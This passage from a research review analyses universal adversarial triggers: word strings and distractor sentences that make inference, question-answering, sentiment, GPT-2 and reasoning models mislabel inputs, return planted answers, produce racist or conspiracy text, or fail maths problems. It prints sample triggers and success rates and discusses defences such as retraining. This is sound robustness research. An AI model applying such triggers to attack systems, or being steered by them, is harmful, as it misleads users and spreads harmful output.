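Associations alone do not explain the effect of these triggers, because words like "animal" and "outdoors" do not turn contradictions into entailments as easily as "nobody" turns entailments into contradictions. Without a trigger, DA labelled 5.10% of contradiction pairs as entailment. That share fell to 0.03% with "joyously" and to 2.87% or less with the other four words that Wallace and colleagues list for this class. The predictions that did change went to neutral.

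Wallace and colleagues suspect that the reason is word overlap. Models tend to predict entailment when the hypothesis repeats the words of the premise, which is reasonable on SNLI. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of entailed hypotheses used only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. A fixed trigger cannot reproduce this overlap because the words it would need to repeat differ from one premise to the next. In the caption example, "The pets are sitting on a couch" shares two of its seven words with the premise, "are" and "a". Adding "outdoors", the trigger meant to suggest entailment, makes that two of eight and lowers the overlap from 29% to 25%. Only a word found in most premises, such as "a", could raise the overlap, and such words convey little about the scene. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) mentions an earlier test that deliberately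 lowered the overlap by adding "and true is true" to hypotheses, which doesn't change the right answer.

Overlap explains why contradictions do not become entailments, but not why so few become neutral. Verma and Agarwal (2024), in *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks*, offer an explanation for both. Contradictory hypotheses often contain words that signal their label, and a trigger adds a word without removing any. If the hypothesis already says that someone is sleeping, the trigger "joyously" has to influence the model more than "sleeping" does. The five words most closely tied to each label had a combined count of 312 for contradiction, 128 for neutral and 57 for entailment. This order fits the results, but five words per label are weak evidence.

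There is also a logical reason for contradiction answers to change less. A premise that rules out "the man is sleeping" also rules out "the man is sleeping joyously". Extra detail can make a true statement uncertain or an uncertain one false, but a false one stays false. A careful reader who treated the trigger as part of the sentence would therefore change many entailment answers and few contradiction answers.

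Verma and Agarwal's experiment supports this. They attacked ELECTRA-small, a compact transformer from 2020, with one-word triggers found on ESIM, and compared the triggers with words drawn at random from SNLI's vocabulary. They also trained the model further on 6,000 pairs, half of which carried triggers, and repeated the test.

| Training and words added | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
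| Original model, no word | 90.23% | 86.70% | 91.06% |
| Original model, random words | 71.20% | 83.98% | 91.57% |
| Original model, triggers | 25.78% | 25.76% | 83.63% |
| Retrained model, no word | 88.92% | 84.81% | 91.16% |
| Retrained model, triggers | 90.13% | 87.53% | 91.96% |

Random words lowered the model's score by 19 points on entailment pairs, mostly because it switched to neutral, and did not lower it on contradiction pairs. The triggers did far more damage on the first two classes, so added detail explains only a small part of their effect. Triggers from an LSTM-based model also worked on a transformer. The ELECTRA figures are averages over several trigger words, so they do not show whether any single word was as destructive as "nobody" was on ESIM.

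Verma and Agarwal retrained the model with the triggers spread evenly over the three labels, so that "nobody" no longer predicted contradiction, and the model recovered almost completely. This is good evidence that the weakness came from the data and not from the model's design, but weaker evidence that retraining works as a defence, because the test used the same kind of trigger as the training. In their work on film reviews, Arockiaraj and colleagues searched for fresh triggers after each round of retraining, and accuracy under attack was still only 49% after 100 rounds.

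Román Jaimes targeted the associations themselves by having a language model rewrite premises so that the same hypothesis was true in one pair and false in another. In the rewritten test data, "nobody is" appears with contradiction only half the time. After training on such pairs, ELECTRA-small got both versions right in 81.0% of cases, up from 63.5%. The experiment did not include triggers.

### What more words add

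Song and colleagues ran the ordinary gradient search against ESIM with triggers of three, five and eight words, as a baseline for their own method. They also tried a much cruder attack, generating 256 random strings of words and keeping the most damaging one. The table shows ESIM's accuracy on held-out pairs, with the result for the gradient search first in each cell and the result for the best random string second.

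| Words added | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.76% | 86.52% | 79.83% |
| 3 | 0.00% / 0.36% | 0.06% / 17.43% | 47.20% / 61.48% |
| 5 | 0.00% / 0.00% | 0.00% / 3.45% | 13.44% / 53.35% |
| 8 | 0.00% / 0.00% | 0.00% / 7.80% | 23.02% / 50.82% |

Longer triggers don't help on entailment pairs. The best random three-word string already cuts accuracy to 0.36%, and the natural-sounding triggers from the same study do at least as well. An attacker who wants to hide entailments has no reason to use more than one word, and so faces no trade-off between strength and length. With the search, three words are also enough for neutral pairs, while random strings need five to come close.

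This table can show an effect of length for the search only on contradiction pairs, and it has no one-word result for them. Arockiaraj and colleagues provide one in their appendix, which reports single-word attacks on SNLI in six directions. The appendix does not name the model, but the model's accuracy without a trigger is 90.96% on entailment, 88.07% on neutral and 79.53% on contradiction. Song and colleagues report the same figures, to two decimals, for ESIM on the development set, which they used for their search, so the two groups almost certainly attacked the same model. The table shows the accuracy that remained on pairs with the true label.

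| True label → target | Hand-picked word | Best random word | Nearest-neighbour search | Gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment → contradiction | except, 5.1% | sisters, 0.6% | nobody, 0.06% | mars, 0.12% |
| Entailment → neutral | spaghetti, 19.6% | zombie, 0.18% | no, 0.18% | joyously, 0.003% |
| Neutral → contradiction | except, 41.2% | no, 3.5% | cat, 0.5% | cats, 2.6% |
| Neutral → entailment | because, 95.7% | rats, 10.4% | mars, 1.4% | mars, 1.4% |
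| Contradiction → neutral | spaghetti, 89.7% | festival, 66.1% | anxiously, 66.0% | joyously, 59.5% |
| Contradiction → entailment | because, 69.6% | talents, 66.7% | touching, 66.7% | amusing, 66.1% |

The 0.003% for "joyously" is probably a misprint for 0.03%, since one pair out of about 3,300 is 0.03%. The arrows show the label each search targeted, not the labels the model predicted. "Mars" is listed for turning neutral pairs into entailments, but it looks much more like the words that signal contradiction, such as "aliens" in the list by Wallace and colleagues.

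Two hand-picked words made the model more accurate on some pairs. "Because" raised accuracy on neutral pairs from 88.1% to 95.7%, and "spaghetti" raised it on contradiction pairs from 79.5% to 89.7%. Associations between words and labels predict such gains. Gururangan and colleagues list "because" as a sign of neutral hypotheses, so adding it pushes the model toward the right answer on neutral pairs but lowers accuracy on other pairs.

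With this one-word result included, development-set accuracy on contradictions falls from 79.5% with no trigger to 59.5% with one word, 46.6% with three and 13.2% with five, then rises to 22.8% with eight. The first word removes 20 points, the next two about 6.5 each, and the fourth and fifth nearly 17 each. On the news classifier, the first word also lowered accuracy substantially, more than any later word, but the fourth and fifth had almost no effect. Each figure comes from one trigger, and two research groups ran the searches, so the smaller effect of the second and third words could be chance. The fall between three and five words is too large to dismiss as chance.

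Against contradictions, the search found "humans possesses energies" with three words, "mammals tall beings interact near" with five and "human humans initiate accomplishment energies near objects near" with eight. Most of these are vague words of the kind that workers used for true captions. Román Jaimes found that 93% of the uses of "a human" and 83% of the uses of "is near" are in entailments. Several such words together can apparently outweigh "sleeping" or "nobody" in the hypothesis, which one alone can't do. "Tall" is associated with neutral instead, which helps just as much because Song and colleagues counted any wrong answer as a success.

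Length itself may also act as a signal. Gururangan and colleagues found that half of the SNLI hypotheses with at least 12 tokens are neutral, while about half of those with five or fewer are entailments. A five-word trigger lengthens an average hypothesis from 8 tokens to 13. A longer trigger should therefore make it easier to switch the model's prediction to neutral and harder to switch it to entailment, whatever words the trigger contains. Song and colleagues do not report which wrong label the model predicted, so their results can't confirm this.

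On contradictions, a random trigger gains little strength from extra words. The best random string lowered accuracy to 61.48% with three words and to 50.82% with eight, a difference of less than 11 points. A three-word trigger found by search lowered accuracy more than the best random eight-word string.

The search did worse with eight words than with five, by almost 10 points on held-out pairs and by a similar margin on the data it was optimising for. The second gap suggests a fault in the search rather than a limit of eight-word triggers. The five-word trigger was the better choice for an attacker relying on this search, because it fooled ESIM more often and would make up 38% of an average hypothesis instead of 49%.

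## Question answering and text generation: which trigger tokens do the work

A classifier chooses from a few fixed labels, so a trigger only has to push it from one label to another. A question-answering model can return any stretch of the text it is given, and a text generator can write anything, so an attacker who wants to control their output has to steer them toward particular content. Researchers have analyzed some of the triggers that do this to see which tokens matter.

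Wallace and colleagues attacked models trained on SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, which contains more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Each answer is a span, or run of consecutive words, in the paragraph. An attacker can therefore plant a false answer in the paragraph, for instance by editing a web page that a search engine or home assistant uses, and try to make the model pick it.

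Each trigger has ten or eleven tokens, counting punctuation, and goes in front of the paragraph. The researchers fixed the false answers in advance and searched only for the tokens around them. The answers were "donald trump" for "who" questions, "january 2014" for "when", "new york" for "where" and a violent four-word phrase for "why". One of the "where" triggers is "; into where : new york where people where where", and the same string has to work on every "where" question and paragraph.

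They built the triggers on BiDAF (Bidirectional Attention Flow), a fairly simple model that gives each word in the paragraph one probability of starting the answer and another of ending it. If the false answer starts at position *s* and ends at position *e*, the search minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p_{\text{start}}(s) - \log p_{\text{end}}(e)$$

If BiDAF gives "new" a 0.2 probability of starting the answer and "york" a 0.5 probability of ending it, the loss is 1.6 + 0.7 = 2.3.

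The table shows how often BiDAF returned exactly the planted answer on questions the search had not used. The middle column comes from a simpler attack without gradients, in which Wallace and colleagues surrounded the planted answer with words drawn at random from those most closely associated with the text around correct answers. They made 20 such triggers for each question type and kept the one that did best on average across five models.

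| Question type | Questions | False answer alone | With associated words | With searched words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 155 | 0.6% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Who | 1,109 | 13.8% | 25.5% | 48.3% |
| When | 713 | 28.6% | 29.1% | 44.0% |
| Where | 478 | 16.9% | 19.9% | 46.7% |

The searched words add 15 to 35 percentage points to what the false answer achieves alone. Most of that gain comes from having the right extra tokens rather than simply more of them. For three of the four question types, the searched words lengthen the trigger from two tokens to ten. The triggers in the middle column, which use associated words instead, are about as long but do much less damage. The associated words add only half a point on "when" questions. They help most on "who" questions, where they provide about a third of the gain that the searched words do.

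On inference data, by contrast, choosing words by their association with a label worked almost as well as a search. Some words in the question-answering triggers also have strong associations. "Because" ranks highest among words before answers to "why" questions, as does "who" among words after answers to "who" questions. Others, such as "how" in a "who" trigger, never appear near the correct answers in the data.

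### What the surrounding words do

The searched words also work with other false answers. Wallace and colleagues replaced "new york" with "los angeles" in the "where" trigger without repeating the search, and the new trigger succeeded on 49.2% of questions. "April 2015" succeeded on 45.3% of "when" questions, and a different violent phrase raised the rate on "why" questions to 44.5%. "Jeff dean" succeeded on 40.8% of "who" questions, less than the 48.3% for the best original trigger.

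A further test suggests that the surrounding words make the planted phrase look like the right type of answer. The researchers cut each question down to its question word, so that "when was the battle?" became "when?". The triggers then succeeded on every "who", "when" and "where" question and on 96% of "why" questions. With the full question, the model can also use the mention of the battle to find the relevant passage, and the attack often fails. A date is an obvious candidate for any "when" question, which may be why "january 2014" works so well without the surrounding words. Answers to "why" questions have no standard form, so the model probably needs a cue like "because" to identify one.

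If the tokens contributed independently, their order would not matter. To test this, Wallace and colleagues shuffled the surrounding tokens ten times and also moved the unshuffled trigger to the end of the paragraph. They had searched for these triggers on two copies of BiDAF at once, so some starting figures are lower than those above.

| Question type | Original | Shuffled, average | Shuffled, best of ten | End of paragraph |
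|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 31.6% | 1.7% | 6.5% | 37.4% |
| Who | 34.4% | 27.8% | 30.7% | 13.5% |
| When | 39.4% | 21.2% | 38.0% | 13.9% |
| Where | 42.9% | 34.8% | 40.8% | 31.6% |

The "why" trigger's strength depends almost entirely on the order of its tokens. In the original order, "because" and a colon come directly before the false answer, and most shuffles break up that sequence. The "who" and "where" triggers lose only about 7 or 8 points on average when shuffled. Both repeat their question word several times, so many shuffles change little.

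Placing a trigger at the end of the paragraph instead of the start can cancel out the whole benefit of extra tokens. The ten-token "when" trigger succeeds on 13.9% of questions at the end, while the two-token false answer alone succeeds on 28.6% at the start. For "who" questions, the ten-token trigger at the end does about as well as two tokens at the start. However, the search optimised the triggers for the start, so a new search for the end might find stronger ones.

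### Removing tokens

Wallace and colleagues also removed tokens from finished triggers. This keeps the remaining tokens and their order the same, whereas a new search at a shorter length can change both. On BiDAF, removing any single token lowered the success rate, as the rule about length would predict.

The result changed when the researchers used the triggers against a version of BiDAF with ELMo embeddings. Without a trigger, this was the most accurate model they tested, answering 71.6% of all questions exactly right, compared with 63.5% for the original BiDAF. They removed tokens from the triggers while checking the effect on the ELMo model, and reported the best shortened trigger for each question type. They did not print the original triggers' success rates beside these results, but each shortened trigger can be matched to its original by its wording. The table combines both sets of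 results with those for the false answer alone. Token counts are in brackets and include punctuation.

| Question type | False answer alone | Best shortened trigger | Full trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 12.9% (4) | 72.9% (8) | 49.7% (11) |
| Who | 1.0% (2) | 9.5% (8) | 7.3% (10) |
| When | 26.5% (2) | 42.8% (7) | 31.4% (10) |
| Where | 0.6% (2) | 51.3% (6) | 30.7% (10) |

For all four question types, the medium-length trigger was the strongest. On "why" questions, removing two punctuation marks and the word "known" raised the number of successful attacks from 77 to 113 out of 155. The best "where" trigger was "where new york where where where", made by removing two punctuation marks, "into" and "people". The removed tokens had helped against BiDAF but weakened attacks on the ELMo model, which Wallace and colleagues take as a sign that the triggers had overfitted to BiDAF.

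The experiment shows that an attacker who can query a new model can sometimes make a ready-made trigger both shorter and stronger. It doesn't show that six or eight tokens is the best length for attacking the ELMo model. The researchers chose which tokens to remove by querying that model, so only the shortened triggers were adjusted to it. A ten-token trigger with eight removable tokens has up to 255 shorter versions that keep the answer, and the best of so many would look good partly by luck. Wallace and colleagues do not report testing the chosen versions on fresh questions. A ten-token trigger found by searching directly on the ELMo model might also have beaten all of these.

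Extra tokens also add much less to a trigger's success rate on other models. QANet, which uses convolutions and self-attention, answered "january 2014" to 19.2% of "when" questions when the trigger was only that date. The full ten-token trigger raised this to only 20.8%, while the same eight extra tokens had added 15 points on BiDAF.

Searching for a trigger on two copies of BiDAF at once often made it more effective against other models without changing its length. The success rate for "who" questions on a BiDAF model that reads individual characters rose from 15.4% to 33.5%. For "where" questions on the ELMo model, it rose from 5.9% to 30.7%. However, the attack on the original model became weaker, with the "who" trigger's success rate falling from 48.3% to 34.4%. When the attacker cannot inspect the target model, the choice of the trigger's ten words can matter more than its length.

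### Steering GPT-2

An attacker targeting a text generator aims for a certain kind of content, because forcing one exact sentence after every possible input is too difficult. Wallace and colleagues made GPT-2 produce racist text with a trigger of six sub-word tokens. To find it, they wrote 30 racist statements and searched for tokens that made GPT-2 more likely to continue with similar ones. The search produced a meaningless string ending in the name of an ethnic group.

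The researchers gave this trigger to the smallest version of GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, and judged 63 of 100 sampled texts explicitly racist. When the prompt was only the group's name, they judged 2 out of 100 explicitly racist. The name alone was therefore not enough, and the attack still worked when they replaced it with the names of other groups. Much of the effect came from the five tokens before the name, which have no clear meaning together.

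Wallace and colleagues compare only a six-token trigger and a one-token trigger and report no results for other lengths, so the comparison does not show how strength changes with length. They also took the single token from the end of the longer trigger instead of searching for the best one-token trigger. A search might have found a single token that did much better than 2%, as it did on inference data, but GPT-2 might equally have needed all six tokens.

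The counts depend on the researchers' own judgement of what is racist, which they describe as highly subjective. The published breakdown also contains an error, because its four categories for the smallest model add up to 110%. The 63% figure appears consistently elsewhere in the paper, so the error is probably in one of the other categories. These problems are far too small to explain the gap between 63% and 2%.

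The same six tokens also worked on a version of GPT-2 three times as large, where 58 of 100 texts were explicitly racist. With 100 samples for each model, the difference of five between the two models could easily be chance. Such easy transfer is much less common between today's models. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that triggers optimised on a small open model succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

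### The same length, very different triggers

Heidenreich and Williams (2021), in *The Earth Is Flat and the Sun Is Not a Star*, tested whether triggers could also control the stance of GPT-2's output on a topic. The four topics were the shape of the Earth, vaccine safety, climate change and the debunked PizzaGate conspiracy theory. For each topic, they wrote target sentences that supported a claim, opposed it or mixed the two. They found 50 triggers for each of the 12 combinations of topic and stance, generated 20 texts with GPT-2 from each trigger and labelled the texts by topic and stance.

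A poster by Heidenreich and Williams about the study states that "Longer UATs are more effective; shorter UATs are stealthier", where UAT stands for universal adversarial trigger. The study did not test either claim, though readers could mistake them for findings. It used the search settings of Wallace and colleagues, including the trigger length of six tokens, and changed only the target sentences.

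The table shows how much triggers of the same length can differ. It gives the average share of on-topic texts, with the result for the best of the 50 triggers in brackets.

| Topic | Supporting sentences | Mixed sentences | Opposing sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat Earth | 17% (75%) | 19% (70%) | 6% (55%) |
| Vaccine safety | 88% (100%) | 83% (100%) | 85% (100%) |
| PizzaGate | 17% (50%) | 50% (95%) | 39% (90%) |
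| Climate change | 85% (100%) | 86% (100%) | 73% (100%) |

For PizzaGate with mixed sentences, the average trigger kept GPT-2 on topic half the time and the best one 95% of the time. The standard deviation across the 50 triggers was 26 percentage points. Each score comes from only 20 texts, so chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 11 points if all the triggers were equally good. Most of the spread therefore reflects real differences between triggers. Comparing one six-token trigger with one eight-token trigger on this topic could easily show a gap of 25 points unrelated to length. Many of the length experiments on classifiers and inference models report only one trigger per length, though their search results may vary less than these.

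The topic mattered too. Six tokens were enough for vaccines and climate change, which probably came up often in GPT-2's training data, but usually too few for a flat Earth, at least with this search. Longer triggers might have helped on the harder topics, but they could not have raised the best score on vaccines, which was already 100%.

Controlling GPT-2's stance was harder than controlling its topic. Texts about climate change tended to accept that humans cause it, and texts about vaccines tended to oppose them, whichever side the target sentences took. The trigger that produced the most support for the view that humans cause climate change came from a search with target sentences opposing that view. The researchers had somewhat more control over stance on PizzaGate and the flat Earth, but far fewer of those texts were on topic.

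*Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) offers a possible reason. It reuses one of the flat-Earth triggers from this study and compares it with different groups of sentences in GPT-2's internal representation. The trigger was close both to sentences claiming that the Earth is flat and to sentences denying it, and some of the resulting texts argued against a flat Earth. A trigger may thus steer the model to a subject without determining what it writes about it.

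Heidenreich and Williams describe these nonsense triggers as benign in appearance, but they also suggest using them to expose automated accounts on social media, because a human would react to one with confusion. A trigger can apparently look harmless and still be easy to notice, even when it is only six tokens long.

### Ordinary sentences in mathematics problems

Newer attacks use complete sentences that look much less suspicious than these strings. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) added irrelevant sentences to mathematics problems and gave the altered problems to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They needed no gradients. GPT-4o proposed additions to a problem, DeepSeek V3 tried to solve the result, and a third language model checked the answer.

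This process made DeepSeek V3 fail on 574 of the 1,618 problems it had solved. Of these altered problems, 114 also made DeepSeek R1, a stronger reasoning model, fail. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand and found that only 60% had kept the original problem's meaning, so some of the apparent errors were correct answers to a different question. From the remaining attacks, they picked three sentences that could follow any problem: advice to save at least 20% of one's earnings, the fact that cats sleep for most of their lives, and a question asking whether the answer could be around 175.

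They tested these sentences on 225 problems with R1 and a smaller model trained on R1's outputs. The table shows how many times more often each model made errors with the sentence than without it.

| Sentence added | Words | DeepSeek R1 | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice about saving | 12 | 1.7× | 1.94× |
| Fact about cats | 9 | 1.0× | 1.24× |
| Question about 175 | 7 | 2.0× | 1.24× |
| Any of the three | – | 3.0× | 2.83× |

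According to the paper's abstract, the sentence about cats more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer, but the results show no increase for R1 and an increase of about a quarter for the smaller model. The damage follows no pattern by length, since the shortest sentence harmed R1 the most and the longest harmed the smaller model the most. The three sentences couldn't reveal such a pattern, because their content differs and Rajeev and colleagues did not lengthen or shorten any of them.

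The question about 175 also isn't really irrelevant, because it suggests an answer. In one example, R1 correctly found that a side of a triangle was 61, but with the question added, it ran into contradictions and settled on 175. A student might also be tempted to answer 175.

The last row also needs caution. R1's error rate rose from 1.5% without a trigger to 4.5% when the researchers counted a problem as failed if any of the three sentences caused an error, which gave the model three chances to fail. If it had an independent 1.5% chance of error on each attempt without a trigger, it would fail at least once in three attempts 4.4% of the time. For the smaller model, the same calculation gives about 8.3%, and the reported figure is 8.0%. Real errors tend to fall on the same hard problems, so three attempts without a trigger would probably produce fewer failures than this. Still, the threefold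 increase is weaker evidence than it seems, and the results for single sentences are a better guide.

The sentences may also do damage by making models' responses longer. R1's response was more than twice its original length in 16.2% of cases, and the smaller model's in 32.5%. For OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, the figures were 9.9% and 6.0%. However, a reasoning model's response length varies between attempts, and Rajeev and colleagues do not report how often it doubled without a trigger.

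Weights & Biases' *Cats confuse reasoning LLM's?* describes a later version of the study with 1,000 grade-school problems and more models. Errors became up to 700% more likely. Telling the models to ignore unrelated statements reduced the errors but did not eliminate them, and further training helped some models but did not protect them against new sentences.

The stealth of these sentences is also untested. They are grammatical and use common words, so filters based on word frequency or language-model loss would be unlikely to flag them. A person would likely notice a remark about cats after a probability problem, but might take it for a mistake or a joke. Rajeev and colleagues say that people ignore the added sentences when solving a problem, but they report no experiment with readers.

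### More irrelevant text

The cat study tested only models from early 2025 or before, and research on newer models has used much longer irrelevant text. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) tests two open models on olympiad-style mathematics problems, with and without a long passage of Shakespeare before each problem. With the passage, accuracy fell from 73.8% to 64.0% for gpt-oss-120b and from 74.5% to 67.8% for Qwen3.5-27B. Mathematical lemmas and proofs had almost the same effect as Shakespeare, so the amount of text seems to have mattered more than its content.

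The models' average reasoning length also fell, from 24,180 tokens to 11,876 for gpt-oss-120b and from 28,771 to 16,415 for Qwen3.5-27B. The short sentences in the cat study were associated with longer responses, so the two kinds of addition may cause errors in different ways. A long passage chosen without a search is also a poor test of stealth because it is easy to notice.

*How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) is closer to a length experiment because it varies the amount of irrelevant information in each problem, from one piece to fifteen. All six models did worse as the amount grew, and accuracy fell faster on problems that required more reasoning steps. On five-step problems, the step accuracy of Grok-3-Beta fell from 43% with one piece to 19% with fifteen. The average loss was less than two points per added piece, a much more gradual decline than the first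 few trigger words caused in a news classifier.

*BanglaMATH* (2025) finds a similar decline in Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 on school mathematics problems in Bangla. Each distracting statement contained one number and fitted naturally into the story. These statements are not universal triggers, because they have to suit each problem. The number of statements is also only a rough substitute for length in tokens.

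The kind of distraction matters as well as the amount. In *DAGGER* (2026), which also uses Bangla problems, the most damaging statements gave quantities for people or things related to the subject of the question. Reasoning models were more robust to distractions than ordinary language models, but their accuracy still fell by 14 to 20 percentage points.

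## Triggers that read like English, at three, five and eight words

An ordinary gradient search scores candidate triggers only by the damage they do, so it tends to return strings like "drown soggy timeout", which readers can recognise as nonsense whether they have three words or eight. Song and colleagues built a search that returns phrases closer to English and compared it with the ordinary search at three, five and eight words. The comparison shows how much strength a natural trigger loses at the same length, or how many extra words it needs to be as strong.

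### Searching among phrases

The method, Natural Universal Trigger Search, uses a text generator trained on one billion words. The generator takes a list of random numbers, called the noise vector. One network turns this vector into an internal code, and a second turns the code into a phrase. Training pushed the generator toward output that resembles real sentences, so most noise vectors produce something close to English.

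The search never picks words directly. It changes the noise vector and lets the generator find the words:

1. Draw a random noise vector *n₀* and generate a phrase from it.
2. Put the phrase in front of a set of inputs and compute the classifier's loss on their correct labels.
3. Move the noise vector in the direction that raises this loss.
4. If the vector is now further than a distance *ε* from *n₀*, pull it back to that distance.
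5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with the new phrase, 1,000 times in all.

Steps 3 and 4 together are

$$n_{k+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\big[\,n_k + \eta\, \nabla_{n}\, \mathcal{L}(f(t; x),\, y)\,\big]$$

where *η* is the step size, *y* is the correct label and Π pulls the vector back into the permitted region. With *ε* = 10, the value Song and colleagues chose, a step that ends 14 units from *n₀* gets pulled back to 10. The limit matters because the generator has only learned to handle typical noise vectors and produces worse English from unusual ones. The researchers tried limits from 2 to 50 and found that a small region made the attack weak while a large one made the phrases unnatural.

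They ran the search from 256 different starting vectors and ranked the resulting phrases by

$$\text{score} = \text{accuracy under attack} + 0.05 \times \text{GPT-2 loss}$$

with the lowest score winning. Accuracy is a fraction here, so one extra unit of GPT-2 loss counts as much as five percentage points of accuracy. For both methods, they limited triggers to words that the classifier and the generator had in common.

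### The price in words

The target was an LSTM that labels film reviews as positive or negative. Song and colleagues excluded a list of opinion words from both searches, as Wallace and colleagues had done, though words such as "riveting" got through. The table gives the model's accuracy on held-out reviews of each class.

| Words added | Positive reviews, natural | Positive reviews, ordinary | Negative reviews, natural | Negative reviews, ordinary |
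|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.00% | 89.00% | 82.57% | 82.57% |
| 3 | 43.01% | 18.92% | 19.96% | 9.10% |
| 5 | 25.85% | 10.67% | 17.11% | 5.26% |
| 8 | 26.95% | 15.51% | 8.55% | 2.85% |

On negative reviews, an eight-word natural trigger does about as much damage as a three-word ordinary one, with a difference of roughly five reviews out of 900. An attacker who wants a more natural trigger therefore needs five more words for a similar effect. When the trigger is added to a typical 17-word review, those extra words raise its share of the combined text from 15% to 32%.

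On positive reviews, every natural trigger in the study is weaker than even the three-word ordinary trigger. The strongest natural trigger has five words and reduces accuracy to 25.85%. Neither the natural nor the ordinary search found a stronger trigger at eight words than at five, so adding more words alone seems unlikely to close the gap.

In both classes, the gap between the two methods is smallest at eight words. On positive reviews it shrinks from 24 points at three words to 15 at five and 11 at eight, although the last drop comes entirely from the ordinary trigger getting weaker. One possible reason the gap shrinks is that English phrases need words like "the" and "a", which leave little room for other words in a short trigger. The three-word natural trigger for positive reviews is "but neither the", while the eight-word one, "the accident forced the empty windows shut down", has a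 subject, a verb and several gloomy words.

These triggers read naturally only in comparison with ordinary ones. "Combined energy efficiency" could come from a real text, but "a flat explosion empty over" could not, and "will deliver a deeply affected children from parents" becomes ungrammatical at "children".

Song and colleagues also tested natural triggers on models and datasets that had not been used to find them. Triggers found on the LSTM lowered a BERT classifier's accuracy by 14 points on positive reviews and 51 on negative ones. Triggers found on one collection of film reviews lowered accuracy on another by 18 to 34 points. They do not report the same figures for ordinary triggers, so it is unknown how much naturalness reduces transfer.

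### Natural triggers that make a claim

Natural triggers are almost as effective as unnatural ones against the inference model ESIM on two of the three labels. The table shows the model's accuracy when a natural trigger precedes the hypothesis.

| Words added | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.76% | 86.52% | 79.83% |
| 3 | 0.06% | 2.52% | 54.56% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 2.27% | 40.07% |
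| 8 | 0.00% | 3.26% | 26.78% |

The three-word trigger for entailment pairs, "he was jailed", is a complete, ordinary sentence, and it is almost as destructive as a trigger can be.

A trigger that makes sense as a sentence also adds a claim to the hypothesis. If the photo caption describes two people at a market, it does not support "he was jailed", so a careful reader would also stop answering "entailment". The same is true of the five-word trigger, "a man stabbed his son". Part of the fall in accuracy therefore comes from the model responding correctly to a changed hypothesis. An ordinary trigger such as "alien spacecraft naked" has less of this problem because it adds no clear claim.

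Contradiction pairs are a fairer test, since an added claim cannot make a false hypothesis true. Here the natural triggers get stronger at each length, and the five-word "he likes to inspire creativity" lowers accuracy further than the ordinary three-word trigger, which left it at 47.20%. In that comparison, two extra words are enough to make up for the strength lost by making the trigger read naturally. No natural trigger matches the strongest ordinary one, which has five words and lowered accuracy to 13.44%.

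### How well the disguise works

Song and colleagues tested stealth with three automatic measures. Two were word frequency and GPT-2 loss, which they report for the eight-word triggers, and the natural triggers came closer to genuine text on both. The natural sentiment triggers had GPT-2 losses of 6.85 and 6.65, or perplexities of about 940 and 770, which is still several times the perplexity of a plain sentence such as "This film is good".

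The grammar checkers found fewer errors in the natural triggers, but the evidence is thinner than the percentages suggest:

| Task and checker | Natural, errors per 100 words | Ordinary, errors per 100 words |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, Scribens | 12.50 | 15.63 |
| Sentiment, Chegg Writing | 21.88 | 28.13 |
| Inference, Scribens | 2.08 | 4.17 |
| Inference, Chegg Writing | 8.33 | 20.83 |

One trigger of each length for each sentiment class adds up to 32 words, and the Scribens error rates for sentiment fit four errors against five in those 32 words. For inference, the Scribens rates fit one error against two in 48 words. The only sizeable difference is Chegg Writing's result for inference, which fits four errors against ten. The rates combine all three lengths, so we can't tell from them whether the checkers found more errors per word in short triggers or long ones.

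The human study is stronger evidence. Raters accepted 44.27% of texts with a natural trigger, against 22.84% for ordinary triggers and 83.11% for clean text, so the new method closed about a third of the gap between ordinary triggers and clean text. In a separate test, crowdworkers compared a natural and an ordinary trigger side by side, and judged the natural one more natural 77.78% of the time and the ordinary one 10.93% of the time. The gap narrowed to 61.16% against 21.69% when both triggers were placed in front of real text, such as a film review or photo caption, that was unrelated to them.

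Song and colleagues tested triggers of three, five and eight words but reported only one average for each kind of trigger, pooling the three lengths. Their published figures therefore show that natural triggers attract less suspicion than ordinary ones, but not whether shorter triggers are harder to notice. The study could have tested this. Each kind of trigger had 225 texts with five ratings each, so if the lengths were equally common, there were 375 ratings per length, enough to reveal a difference of about ten points.

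In the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, suspicion rose with the share of altered words, but it also varied with how clear participants found the altered text. They suspected a computer's involvement in 86.8% of the texts whose meaning they found unclear but only 25.5% of those they found very clear, compared with 21% of genuine texts. An eight-word trigger with an obvious meaning could therefore draw less suspicion than three words of gibberish, even though it takes up more of the text. The survey covered only word replacement, so this remains a guess about triggers.

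### Is there an inherent trade-off?

Song and colleagues write that there is "no inherent tradeoff between naturalness and attack success". They base this on a correlation of −0.08 between accuracy under attack and GPT-2 loss across 256 candidates for an eight-word trigger against negative reviews. Stronger triggers were slightly less natural, but the correlation accounts for less than 1% of the variation and could easily be chance.

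When strength and naturalness are unrelated, an attacker can get both by generating enough candidates and keeping one that is good on both. The candidates left accuracy at 23% on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and had an average GPT-2 loss of 7.93, with a standard deviation of 0.85. The top-ranked trigger left accuracy at 8.55% and had a loss of 6.65, about one and a half standard deviations better than average on each measure. If the two measures are independent and roughly normal, about one candidate in 200 does that well on both, so 256 attempts should produce one or two.

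Ranking the triggers for naturalness also weakened them very little. When the researchers chose the eight-word triggers by accuracy alone, accuracy under attack was 26.84% on positive reviews and 7.68% on negative ones. Including GPT-2 loss in the ranking raised these figures to 26.95% and 8.55%. It also lowered the loss from 8.80 to 6.85 and from 8.88 to 6.65, which makes the triggers' perplexity seven to nine times lower.

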